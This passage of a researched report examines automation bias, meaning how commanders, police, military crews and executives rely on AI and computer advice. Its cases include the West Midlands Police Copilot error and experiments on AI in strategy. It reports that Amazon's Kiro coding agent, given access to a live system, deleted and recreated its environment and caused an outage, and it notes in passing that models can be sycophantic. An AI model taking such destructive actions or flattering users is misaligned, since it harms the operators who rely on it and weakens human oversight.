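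Christopher Whyte's simulation tested how almost 700 professionals reacted to AI-driven attacks, not how they used advice from AI, so it can't show whether a commander would follow a wrong forecast. The West Point cadets did receive wrong advice, but they were identifying aircraft in ten seconds and weren't commanding anyone.

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes a pilot in which municipal staff asked in interviews who would be responsible if an AI recommendation was wrong. The developers began logging every recommendation with its time, data sources and model version. Staff then rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5 on average, which the paper describes as an increase. But logging recommendations doesn't make them more accurate, so the higher rating isn't evidence that staff had become better at judging when to trust them.

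A log that an inquiry will examine may also make incident commanders less willing to override, by adding to the fear of blame that already discourages them. Clinicians who tried an AI system for medical emergencies in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) worried that ignoring its advice could lose them their team's trust or lead to legal trouble. One thought junior physicians would find the advice harder to ignore. Twelve participants still ignored the recommendations.

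Commanders' experience with older decision aids suggests that many would not use a new one enough to over-rely on it. *The current state and future needs of decision making* (Bearman, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 154 Australian emergency decision makers and interviewed 36. Most found their organisations' decision tools clear and easy to use, but others said that the tools took too long or didn't apply in most situations. These were not AI tools, and AI could at least make them faster.

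Bearman and colleagues also describe a 2001 study in which fire commanders relied on recognising familiar patterns in simple incidents, but deliberated more when an incident was unfamiliar and resources were short. In a 2017 study they describe, maritime rescuers went back to intuition when complexity was very high. Advice that needs thought may therefore be most useful in moderately difficult incidents, and least likely to be considered in the most difficult ones.

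Fire services already train commanders in simulated incidents, so a direct test would not be hard to arrange. Researchers could add a fire-spread forecast that underestimates the fire's speed in a known share of the exercises, and record each commander's plan before and after the forecast appears.

### Dismissed alarms at Enbridge

An instructive case of control room staff wrongly dismissing a warning predates today's AI. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded in the Edmonton control room, but the rupture had happened during a planned shutdown, when odd readings are common. Staff attributed the alarms to column separation, a pocket of vapour in the pipe that can produce the same readings as a leak.

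The control room staff restarted the pipeline twice, and about 81% of the oil escaped during those restarts, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2012 report on the accident. The staff learned of the spill after 17 hours, when a worker from a local gas company phoned to report it. By then more than 840,000 gallons had escaped.

The staff under-relied on the alarms. They discussed the alarms repeatedly and each time settled on the harmless explanation, so general distrust doesn't explain this well. Enbridge's rule for this situation required them to shut the line down if they couldn't resolve the problem within ten minutes. They pumped for much longer because they believed they already knew what the problem was.

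Pumping in more oil was a way to tell the two explanations apart. If there was only vapour in the pipe, the pressure should have recovered, and it didn't. An AI assistant might have helped by stating this test before the restart and reporting ten minutes later that the pressure had not recovered. But an assistant that only offered plausible reasons for the alarms could have suggested column separation too, giving the staff another reason to keep pumping.

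### Diagnosing technology outages

Engineers who run online services face a similar problem when a service fails, because one fault can set off hundreds of alarms. Suppose customers can't pay because a new version of the login program has overloaded a database that the payment program also uses. The payment program produces most of the errors, but restarting it wouldn't help.

An AI tool for this work reads performance measurements, error logs and records of how each request passed from one program to another. It looks for the component that went wrong first and checks whether the others depend on it. Then it proposes a root cause and a fix, such as restoring the previous version of the login program. An engineer can approve the fix, or the tool may have permission to apply it without approval.

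Xu and colleagues tested the diagnostic step in *OpenRCA* (2025), a benchmark of 335 failures from three companies' systems. Models had to work out when each failure began, which component caused it and why. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5, solved 11.3% of the cases. Models have since improved so much that this figure is only a historical baseline.

A correct diagnosis can still come with a harmful fix. Under the override rule, an engineer can approve a fix on fairly weak evidence if the fix is easy to undo, as restoring an earlier version usually is. The engineer needs to be much more certain before approving a deletion.

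The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. This caused a 13-hour interruption, in one region of China, to a service that customers use to track their costs. Amazon called it "user error, not AI error", saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any tool could have done the same damage.

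The case is weak evidence of automation bias because the engineers had let the agent act, rather than reading a bad recommendation and approving it. It does show that a human in the loop offers little protection if the system's permissions allow it to act without that person's approval. Amazon later required a second person's review for access to live systems.

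## Documented cases of false AI output reaching commanders

When an AI system produces something false and a bad decision follows, automation bias is the obvious suspect. A case supports that diagnosis only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system's output was wrong.
2. Contrary evidence was available to the person in time to affect the decision.
3. The person gave the output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence warranted.

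The second condition guards against hindsight. A commander who acts on a false report that nobody could have checked has made a mistake, but not necessarily because of bias. The third condition is the hardest to prove. Someone who follows a system that is right 99 times out of 100 will occasionally be wrong, but following it may still have been the best choice under the override rule. Experimenters can compare people who receive the system's advice with people who receive the same advice from a human, or no advice at all. Investigators have a single event and no comparison group, so they have to look for other signs, such as a log entry showing that an officer saw the contrary evidence and went ahead anyway.

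The person must also have known that the output came from a machine. An officer who believes a false sentence in a colleague's email is trusting the colleague, even if the colleague copied it from a chatbot.

### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Israel's Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had recommended that away supporters get no tickets, and Birmingham's safety advisory group, which brings together the council, the police and other agencies, had advised Aston Villa to that effect. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave the home secretary a preliminary account of how the force reached its view. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings.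 The day after Cooke's account, the force's chief constable supplied some missing dates in a letter to MPs (Guildford, 2026).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager uses Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and the silver commander receives the result by email |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager includes the result in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
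| 1 October | An officer speaks to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the safety advisory group orally |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with false claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises that away fans should get no tickets |
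| 24 October | The group meets again and receives a written report that includes the false match |

Copilot generated a false claim that Maccabi had played West Ham United on 9 November 2023. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, so anyone who looked up West Ham's results would have found the error in a minute. Nobody corrected it in the almost seven weeks before it went into the written report.

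The force did not put the report through the checks that might have caught the false match. Cooke found that some of the material had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The force therefore never properly validated everything it relied on, although the group's chair had asked for "robust" information. But the false match came from the intelligence manager, so sending the report back through the intelligence structure would have helped only if someone there had looked up the match independently.

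On 17 September, the day of the gold meeting, an assistant chief constable told an ethics panel that the force already had a policy on who could use Copilot and for what, but that plans for training were still in progress, according to minutes obtained by The JC, a Jewish newspaper. By Guildford's dates, the intelligence manager had run the search 12 days before the panel met, although the newspaper presents the panel's questions as an early warning, a month before the force decided to use AI.

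### Whether the false match caused the ban

Many accounts attribute the ban to the hallucination. The full headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the decision to exclude the fans. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the watchdog for England and Wales, comes close to the same claim when it writes that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban (IOPC, 2026), but the group had advised the ban eight days before that briefing.

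The false match did not cause the original ban. The group gave its advice after two oral briefings. Cooke reviewed recordings of both and was satisfied that the silver commander's first briefing was not materially inaccurate. The second did not repeat the errors in the gold commander's letter or include those that later appeared in the written report.

The timing also suggests that the false match had little influence on the force's decision. The silver commander had the match from 5 September, but the force initially planned to accommodate Maccabi's supporters. It changed its mind after the conversation with the Dutch police and after reading official Dutch reports. In a review, the national football policing unit called the events in Amsterdam the "tipping point", according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs. The sentence about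 West Ham, as Cooke quotes it, doesn't mention disorder, so it gave the force little reason to exclude anyone.

Other AI output may have influenced the ban, however. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. It believes that some of these were in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. The oral briefing on 16 October left out the letter's errors, but Cooke points out that the gold and silver commanders would still have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend. The committee does not say which claims came from Copilot, and Cooke traces only the false match to it, so nobody outside the inquiries can tell how much AI-generated claims influenced the ban, if at all.

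The false match could have affected the decision on 24 October, when the group met again to decide whether the ban was justified after heavy public criticism, including from the prime minister. Its chair said it would treat the written report as the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The review began with more mistakes than the group had heard the first time, although a fresh look at the evidence is supposed to catch earlier mistakes.

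### Confirmation bias or automation bias

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. The false match is the most famous, but several others would have mattered more to someone deciding whether Maccabi's fans were dangerous.

| Claim in the written report | What the Dutch police or official Dutch reports indicated |
|---|---|
| Police deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they deployed 1,200 |
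| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and people damaged other taxis |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

According to the force's own records, the Dutch commanders had put the number of officers at about 2,000, and the gold commander used that figure on 10 October. Two weeks later the force was giving the figure as 5,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israel match in Paris. Guildford eventually described the figure as a "professional assumption".

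Apart from the false match, every error on Cooke's list made the disorder look worse or the fans more threatening, though he was giving examples and may have left others out. If the force had only been careless, some of its mistakes should have made the fans look better. Cooke concluded that the force's assessment was influenced by *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, whether it comes from a person or a machine. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee agreed on both points, although it could not rule out political pressure.

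Confirmation bias is enough to explain the claims about Amsterdam, without automation bias. The force exaggerated what Dutch officers had told it directly, so there is no sign that it treated claims from people more carefully than claims from Copilot. It also didn't consult police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently, and it consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Both groups might have given it reasons to reconsider.

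The false match is the best candidate for automation bias in the affair because it didn't support anybody's view of the fans. It easily meets the first two conditions, since it was wrong and the correct information was public. Whoever ran the search and passed on the answer without checking it probably trusted Copilot too much. It is less clear that the commanders did, because they may have thought they were reading a colleague's research. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford and an assistant chief constable did not know about it at first.

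Guildford did not learn where the sentence came from until about eleven weeks after it appeared in the report. In December 2025 he told MPs that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that an officer had found the match through Google. Three days later he learned about the Copilot search, then wrote to the committee to apologise. The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally but criticised his lack of "professional curiosity", because it had asked him about AI in December and others in the force knew the answer by January.

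The safety advisory group could have challenged the force, because much of the evidence about Amsterdam was public. The committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. Cooke adds that the force presented its case so emphatically, with so many senior officers in the room, that members had little choice. The group did put humans in the loop, but it could hardly check the force's claims independently when nearly all its information came from the police.

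Cooke also criticised the force for not declaring a critical incident once public concern was mounting. The situation clearly met the College of Policing's definition of one, and declaring it should have brought closer scrutiny. Guildford retired in January, and the acting chief constable, Scott Green, declared a critical incident on his first day. The JC reported that he also suspended the use of Copilot until the force had guidelines.

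In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff, naming only Guildford. It sees an indication that three of the five may have committed gross misconduct: Guildford, one other officer and the staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. That officer, who led the work on the written report, allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate. The IOPC has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

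### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials determined that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's story. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that military planes were in the air by then.

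The story relies on four anonymous sources. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Officials had checked whether the report was true, but the claim about war is a guess about what China would have done if Americans had boarded the ship.

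CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going. Keating notes that CNN also did not explain how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error was discovered. The chatbot may have mistranslated a cargo list, mistaken an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one or invented a detail while summarising other reports. A translator would have caught the first error and an engineer the second, but to catch the third, someone would have had to check the original reports.

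Keating thinks the incident looks like "a textbook example" of automation bias, but the public evidence doesn't support that much confidence. If CNN's sources are right, the output was wrong. Somebody found contrary evidence before the boarding, but the analyst may not have had access to it. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot blindly or checked its answer against a source that was also wrong. Keating also describes automation bias partly as a rise in the human share of errors as systems become more automated. That share would rise even if people made no more mistakes than before, because the machines made fewer.

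Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford University, gave Keating a more modest explanation. She said that bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain their information is and where it came from, and that AI makes it easier for them to feel sure of an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. On this view, the chatbot made an old fault worse, and the commanders who planned the boarding may not have known that AI was involved.

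Those commanders probably had time to trace the claim to its source. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so unless this one was close to port, a delay of a few hours would have done little harm, while a needless boarding could have done a great deal. Officials did eventually check, and the operation stopped, so if the sources are right, human oversight worked, but dangerously late.

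### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the US military uses for command and control, but that Maven's role is still in question. Old data, the speed of the campaign and AI could each have caused the strike without the others, though commentators often fail to distinguish them.

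Outdated data can lead to deadly strikes without any AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not show the embassy at its new address. If the record for the Minab site was out of date, a program that displayed it unchanged made no error, and an officer reading the record on paper would have seen the same information.

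The pace of strikes affects whether anyone catches an old record. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, in a barrage that Maven made possible. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer to check the school, because many people can review targets at the same time and armed forces usually choose targets for the first day of a war well in advance. The time someone spent reviewing the school and the age of their information matter more than this average, but neither is public.

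AI's role in the strike could have been anything from trivial to decisive. Maven may have stored the old record, shown it on a map, ranked the site among other targets or recommended striking it. Only a ranking or a recommendation would be advice that people could over-rely on. After the strike, Palantir upgraded the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. The upgrade suggests that the company saw a weakness there, but not that Maven had recommended striking the school.

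The first condition for automation bias is that an AI system produced a false output, and no public evidence shows that this happened at Minab. If Maven did recommend the school, the next question would be whether the people approving the strike had recent images or other evidence that children were using the building.

Keating also discusses Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying Hamas members as targets. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that personnel in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output, despite evidence that it was wrong in up to 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputes this account. If the account is right, it comes closer than Minab to meeting the third condition, because it describes how people treated the output. But if senior officers knew the error rate and still told their staff to approve targets quickly, the main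 fault was their decision to accept so many wrongful deaths, and a more skeptical junior officer could have done little about it.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Investigators have examined two older military cases much more fully. In both, a crew had to decide within minutes whether to believe a computer about an approaching aircraft, though neither case involved AI in today's sense.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The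 crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Tornado case meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful. The crew thought a missile was heading for them, and they could not easily ask anyone with a wider view of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, since the jet's flight path was about to change. But the crew believed that waiting for this evidence would put their lives at risk.

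The criticism of the people who prepared the crew is stronger. Many coalition aircraft were flying, while Iraq's air force did not fly at all during the invasion. An apparent anti-radiation missile was therefore far more likely to be a false alarm than a real attack, as with the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen. The board found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq, and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

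In April 2003 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had trained to trust the software. It also calculated that, with 41,000 coalition sorties and some 60 Patriot units, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a tiny chance of error each time made it likely that a battery would eventually fire at one.

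On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings show the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that the plane was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

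US Navy investigators suggested that one operator was convinced the plane was an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". When another officer said it might be a commercial flight, the captain acknowledged the warning but still fired.

It is fair to say that the crew rejected correct information, but the equipment made that information hard to use. The display gave the plane's altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the plane was climbing. The military code probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had left. An operator had apparently kept his equipment pointed there after the airliner took off, so he attached an accurate reading to the wrong plane.

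The Vincennes crew gave too little weight to the system's main output, which was right, so the case isn't automation bias. Telling crews to be more sceptical of their computers might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655. The same instruction can help or harm depending on whether the computer is right, so crews need a way to judge its output.

In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whom Keating presents as most people's idea of a human in the loop, correctly judged the warning to be false. He later explained that he doubted this particular warning because a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen, and because ground radar had not confirmed them.

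### What the cases share

| Case | Was the output wrong? | Was contrary evidence within reach? | Did people give the output undue weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The West Ham match | Yes | Yes, in public match results | Probably at the search; unclear for the commanders |
| The Chinese ship | Yes, according to anonymous sources | Yes for officials; unknown for the analyst | Unknown |
| Minab | Unknown whether AI produced any false output | Unknown | Unknown |
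| The Tornado | Yes | Very little, in about a minute | Yes, largely because of their training |
| The Vincennes | No, for altitude and the civilian code | Not applicable | No, they gave it too little |

No case meets all three conditions beyond doubt for the person who made the final decision. The search for Maccabi's last match in the UK is the clearest candidate, but it played only a small part in a bad decision that had larger causes.

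In most of these cases, the false claim fitted what people already expected. West Midlands Police expected trouble from Maccabi's fans, the crew of the Vincennes were already in a battle, and the Patriot crews had trained for incoming missiles. A report of nuclear components on a ship in the Middle East would have seemed plausible during a war with Iran. The West Ham match is the exception, and it probably went uncorrected because nobody thought it important enough to look up.

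Commanders also tended to receive the computer's output through other people. The captain of the Vincennes listened to what his crew called out, which the recordings in the ship's own computers contradicted. Copilot's answer went from a search to an email, then into the silver commander's plan, a gold briefing and a report to another organisation. In experiments on automation bias, participants usually see the advice themselves and know that it comes from a machine. A gold commander reading the eighth page of a briefing may not know that any of it came from AI, and so has no reason to apply any caution learned about AI.

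These cases can't show how often false AI output reaches commanders. They became public because people died, journalists had sources or MPs kept asking questions. If Copilot had invented a match in the file for an uncontroversial fixture, the error would probably have stayed in the file.

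## AI advice in strategic decisions

Most of the evidence on AI advice in strategic decisions comes from experiments and simulations, because companies seldom investigate their own decisions as thoroughly as MPs and inspectors investigated the Maccabi ban. If a company buys a rival on a chatbot's advice and the purchase disappoints, its executives can blame the market or bad luck, and perhaps nobody will reread the conversation.

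### How leaders use AI in strategy

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. The share who consult it on strategy is probably smaller, since these figures cover AI use in general. Companies that sell AI, such as IBM, publish more striking numbers. IMD's *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era* (2025) repeats IBM's finding that 61% of chief executives are adopting AI agents, but also quotes Amar Bhidé, a Columbia University professor, who thinks chief executives "fib".

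Leaders can use AI for several parts of a strategic decision, and some kinds of bad advice are much easier to discover than others.

| Use | Example of a request | What would reveal a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How large will this market be in three years? | The market's actual size, three years later |
| Generating options | What else could we do with this factory? | Often nothing, because nobody tries the options the AI left out |
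| Evaluating options | Which of these five companies should we buy? | The results of the chosen company, but not of the other four |
| Simulating rivals | How would our main competitor respond to a price cut? | The competitor's response, if the company does cut its prices |
| Challenging a plan | What could make this expansion fail? | A failure for a reason the AI missed |

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tried several of these uses with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. They told it about a business school that planned to use a billion-dollar donation to specialise in technology and entrepreneurship, and asked for objections. It produced 15, including the risk that a curriculum built around current technology would soon be obsolete. They argue that AI suits this job because it is cheap and, unlike an employee, has no inhibitions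 about contradicting a chief executive. But models can be sycophantic, so a leader should ask for objections rather than ask whether the plan is good.

Models seem to be better at finding options than at choosing among them. In a study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, language models outperformed people at finding possible analogies for a strategic problem, but not at picking ones that matched it, according to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026). For example, a chatbot might quickly suggest ten companies that moved from selling products to selling subscriptions, even though all ten had customers who bought every month and the company asking has customers who buy once a decade.

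### Why over-reliance is harder to detect

Slow feedback makes it almost impossible for a board to measure its over-reliance on AI. A board would need the outcomes of about 180 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling whether its AI adviser is right 70% of the time or only 60%. At five major decisions a year, that would take 36 years, but developers replace their models every few months. A manager who makes routine sales forecasts could collect as many outcomes in weeks.

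*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay introducing a special issue of *Strategy Science*, predicts that companies will first delegate the strategic tasks on which they can best measure AI's performance, rather than those that need the deepest reasoning. That order is sensible, but a leader who has watched a model forecast demand accurately for two years may then trust its advice on a merger, even though its record on demand is weak evidence that it can judge mergers.

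Experts also disagree about what good advice looks like. Csaszar and colleagues studied a competition in which experienced investors scored the same start-up plans. The reliability of a single investor's score was only 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement. When an executive follows an AI's bad recommendation, at least one respected investor would probably have recommended the same thing.

Advice can even be right for one company and wrong for two. Imagine a market that would earn a single entrant £30 million but would cost two entrants £10 million each. If $p$ is the chance that the rival enters, entering has an expected value of

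$$30(1-p) - 10p = 30 - 40p,$$

so a company should enter only if $p$ is below 75%. If both companies ask the same model and it recommends entry to both, each may estimate $p$ at 30% when it is really close to 100%. An auditor who read either company's file would find nothing wrong with the analysis. The mistake becomes visible only when someone compares the two files, which rivals have good reasons not to allow.

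### The Nvidia experiment

Share-price forecasts avoid some of these problems because anyone can check them within weeks. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, reported an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Participants looked at a recent share-price chart for Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own. Afterwards everyone made a second forecast.

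Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, gives the main results:

| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the forecast price | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals, such as $142.37 | More common | Less common |

The researchers treated decimals in a forecast as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can predict a share price to the cent. This sign is indirect, because participants may have copied the decimals from ChatGPT, and someone can write down $142.37 while doubting it. Asking participants for a range they were 90% sure would contain the price would have measured their confidence better.

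The accuracy result depends heavily on how one share's price moved over one month. If Nvidia's price finished below most people's forecasts, anything that made people more optimistic would have seemed to make them less accurate. A sharp rise could have reversed the ranking. Having 300 participants doesn't solve this, because they all forecast the same share, so one piece of news could make them all wrong.

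Other research suggests that the direction of the error may be systematic. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models projected recent price trends into the future, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Green said in a talk about the research that rewording the prompt reduced the extrapolation only modestly, even though the models could explain the biases they were showing. An executive who showed a model the chart of a fast-rising share would therefore probably have received a forecast that it would keep rising.

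Parra-Moyano and colleagues also suggest that the detail in ChatGPT's answers impressed executives, that the model lacks the unease people feel at a soaring price, and that people in groups moderate their views to avoid looking naive. An experiment with two groups can't separate these causes. The researchers recommend consulting ChatGPT and then discussing its answer with colleagues, but neither group did this. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, so the effect may be larger or smaller with current tools.

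### AI as entrepreneur and investor

AI has done much better at writing and judging plans for new companies. Csaszar and colleagues took five accepted and five rejected plans from applicants to a European start-up accelerator, which gave each chosen company €30,000, office space and mentoring. They gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and asked it to write the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investment experience scored a mixture of human and AI plans without knowing which were which.

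The AI plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and evaluators were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. The AI versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the plans the accelerator had rejected, but no higher than the plans it had accepted.

Better prose is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had an AI correct the grammar and spelling of the human plans. But the entrepreneurs had already done part of the strategic work by finding a problem that customers might pay to solve. Ten plans are also a small sample of business ideas, however many people score them. Evaluators who said they would probably invest had no money at stake.

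The same study tested GPT-3.5 as a judge of 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores of the human judges, who were venture capitalists and other investors. The human judges agreed so little with one another that a single investor's scores would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.38 with the average of four other investors. GPT-3.5 was therefore probably better than a typical investor at predicting a panel's scores.

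*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) measured predictions against real outcomes instead of the judgments of an investor panel, which can be wrong about which companies will succeed. Language models compared 30 technology ventures still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have remembered the results. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final outcomes, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for human evaluators. Combining people with AI did not beat the best model alone, which matches the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analyses.

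This is strong evidence that AI can forecast some business outcomes better than people. It may succeed with Kickstarter campaigns and fail with Nvidia because thousands of professional traders have already built most of what they know into Nvidia's share price, whereas nobody has done the same for a new gadget. But a campaign ends within weeks, and its success depends on how appealing a product looks to strangers. A company choosing a market for the next decade also has to consider its own staff and factories and how rivals will react.

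Acquisitions are closer to the decisions boards make. In another paper from the *Strategy Science* issue, Qu, Kumar and Tong used machine learning to predict how the stock market would react to acquisition announcements, and found that the predictions improved the choice of deals and targets. The market's first reaction is only a guess about whether a merger will work, so a board that used these predictions would be choosing deals that investors like when they are announced.

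### Simulated companies and sudden shocks

Simulations let researchers observe a series of strategic decisions and their consequences within hours. In 2024, Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, a team connected with the University of Cambridge, had 344 people run a simulated car company. Some were students and others were senior executives at a South Asian bank. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, played the same game and beat the best human players on most measures. OODA Loop's *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a short summary of the study, highlights product design and market optimisation as the model's strengths.

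Yet the game's virtual board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the best students. The model had tuned the company closely to current conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as the Covid-19 collapse in demand. The best executives made much the same mistake, while the best students stayed more flexible. A board that compared its AI adviser with its executives only in calm years would have seen the AI's advantage and missed this weakness.

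*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery company for eight years and divides its research budget between an established technology, which earns about 80% of revenue at the start, and an emerging one. Each year the model received data on sales, customers and research results, then set prices, sales forecasts and budgets. The researchers changed the names of the company and its products so that models could not reproduce a winning strategy memorized from the teaching materials.

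A combined score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the emerging technology's revenue in the final year. Models from 2022 and 2023 did poorly. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students, and OpenAI's small o3-mini did best. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the second half of 2025, scored below the students. GPT-5, for example, made good profits but stopped spending on the emerging technology, on the grounds that it would take too long to develop and didn't suit current customers.

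Whether that was a mistake depends partly on the scoring, since an owner who cared only about profit over the eight years might have been pleased with GPT-5. The students also had an advantage because they were taking a course on innovation and could guess what the exercise was about. When Allen and McDonald changed the instructions to stress the emerging technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, while o3-mini invested too much in it and did much worse.

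Developers have since released newer models, which may not show this decline. It still matters to anyone who relies on such advice, because a trusted model's replacement may recommend the opposite strategy. A company that had learned to trust the balance o3-mini recommended between old and new products would have had no reason to expect its successor to recommend abandoning the new ones.

### Which managers benefit

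The same system can help one manager and mislead another. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 976 managers in December 2024, using GPT-4o. Each manager wrote a plan for a start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years, estimated its chance of success and then revised it. One group revised alone and another with an ordinary chatbot. A third used a cut-down version of Aristotle, a system of specialised AI agents that guides managers through a theory of why a strategy should work. In this version, one agent passed each request either to an agent that proposed theories or to one that explained and coached.

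Two experts who did not know how each plan was made also estimated its chance of success before and after the revision. Comparing their estimates with the managers' own is one way to tell justified confidence from over-reliance when there is no agreed right answer. The table shows how many percentage points more each estimate rose than it did for managers who worked alone.

| Managers | System | Managers' own estimate | Experts' estimate |
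|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | Ordinary chatbot | +1.7 | +6.2* |
| All 976 | Aristotle | +3.3* | −0.9 |
| The 113 with PhDs | Ordinary chatbot | +4.7* | +15.9* |
| The 113 with PhDs | Aristotle | +8.4* | +5.0 |
| The 184 with at least ten years in management | Ordinary chatbot | +0.8 | +6.2 |
| The 184 with at least ten years in management | Aristotle | +4.0 | +5.2 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.)

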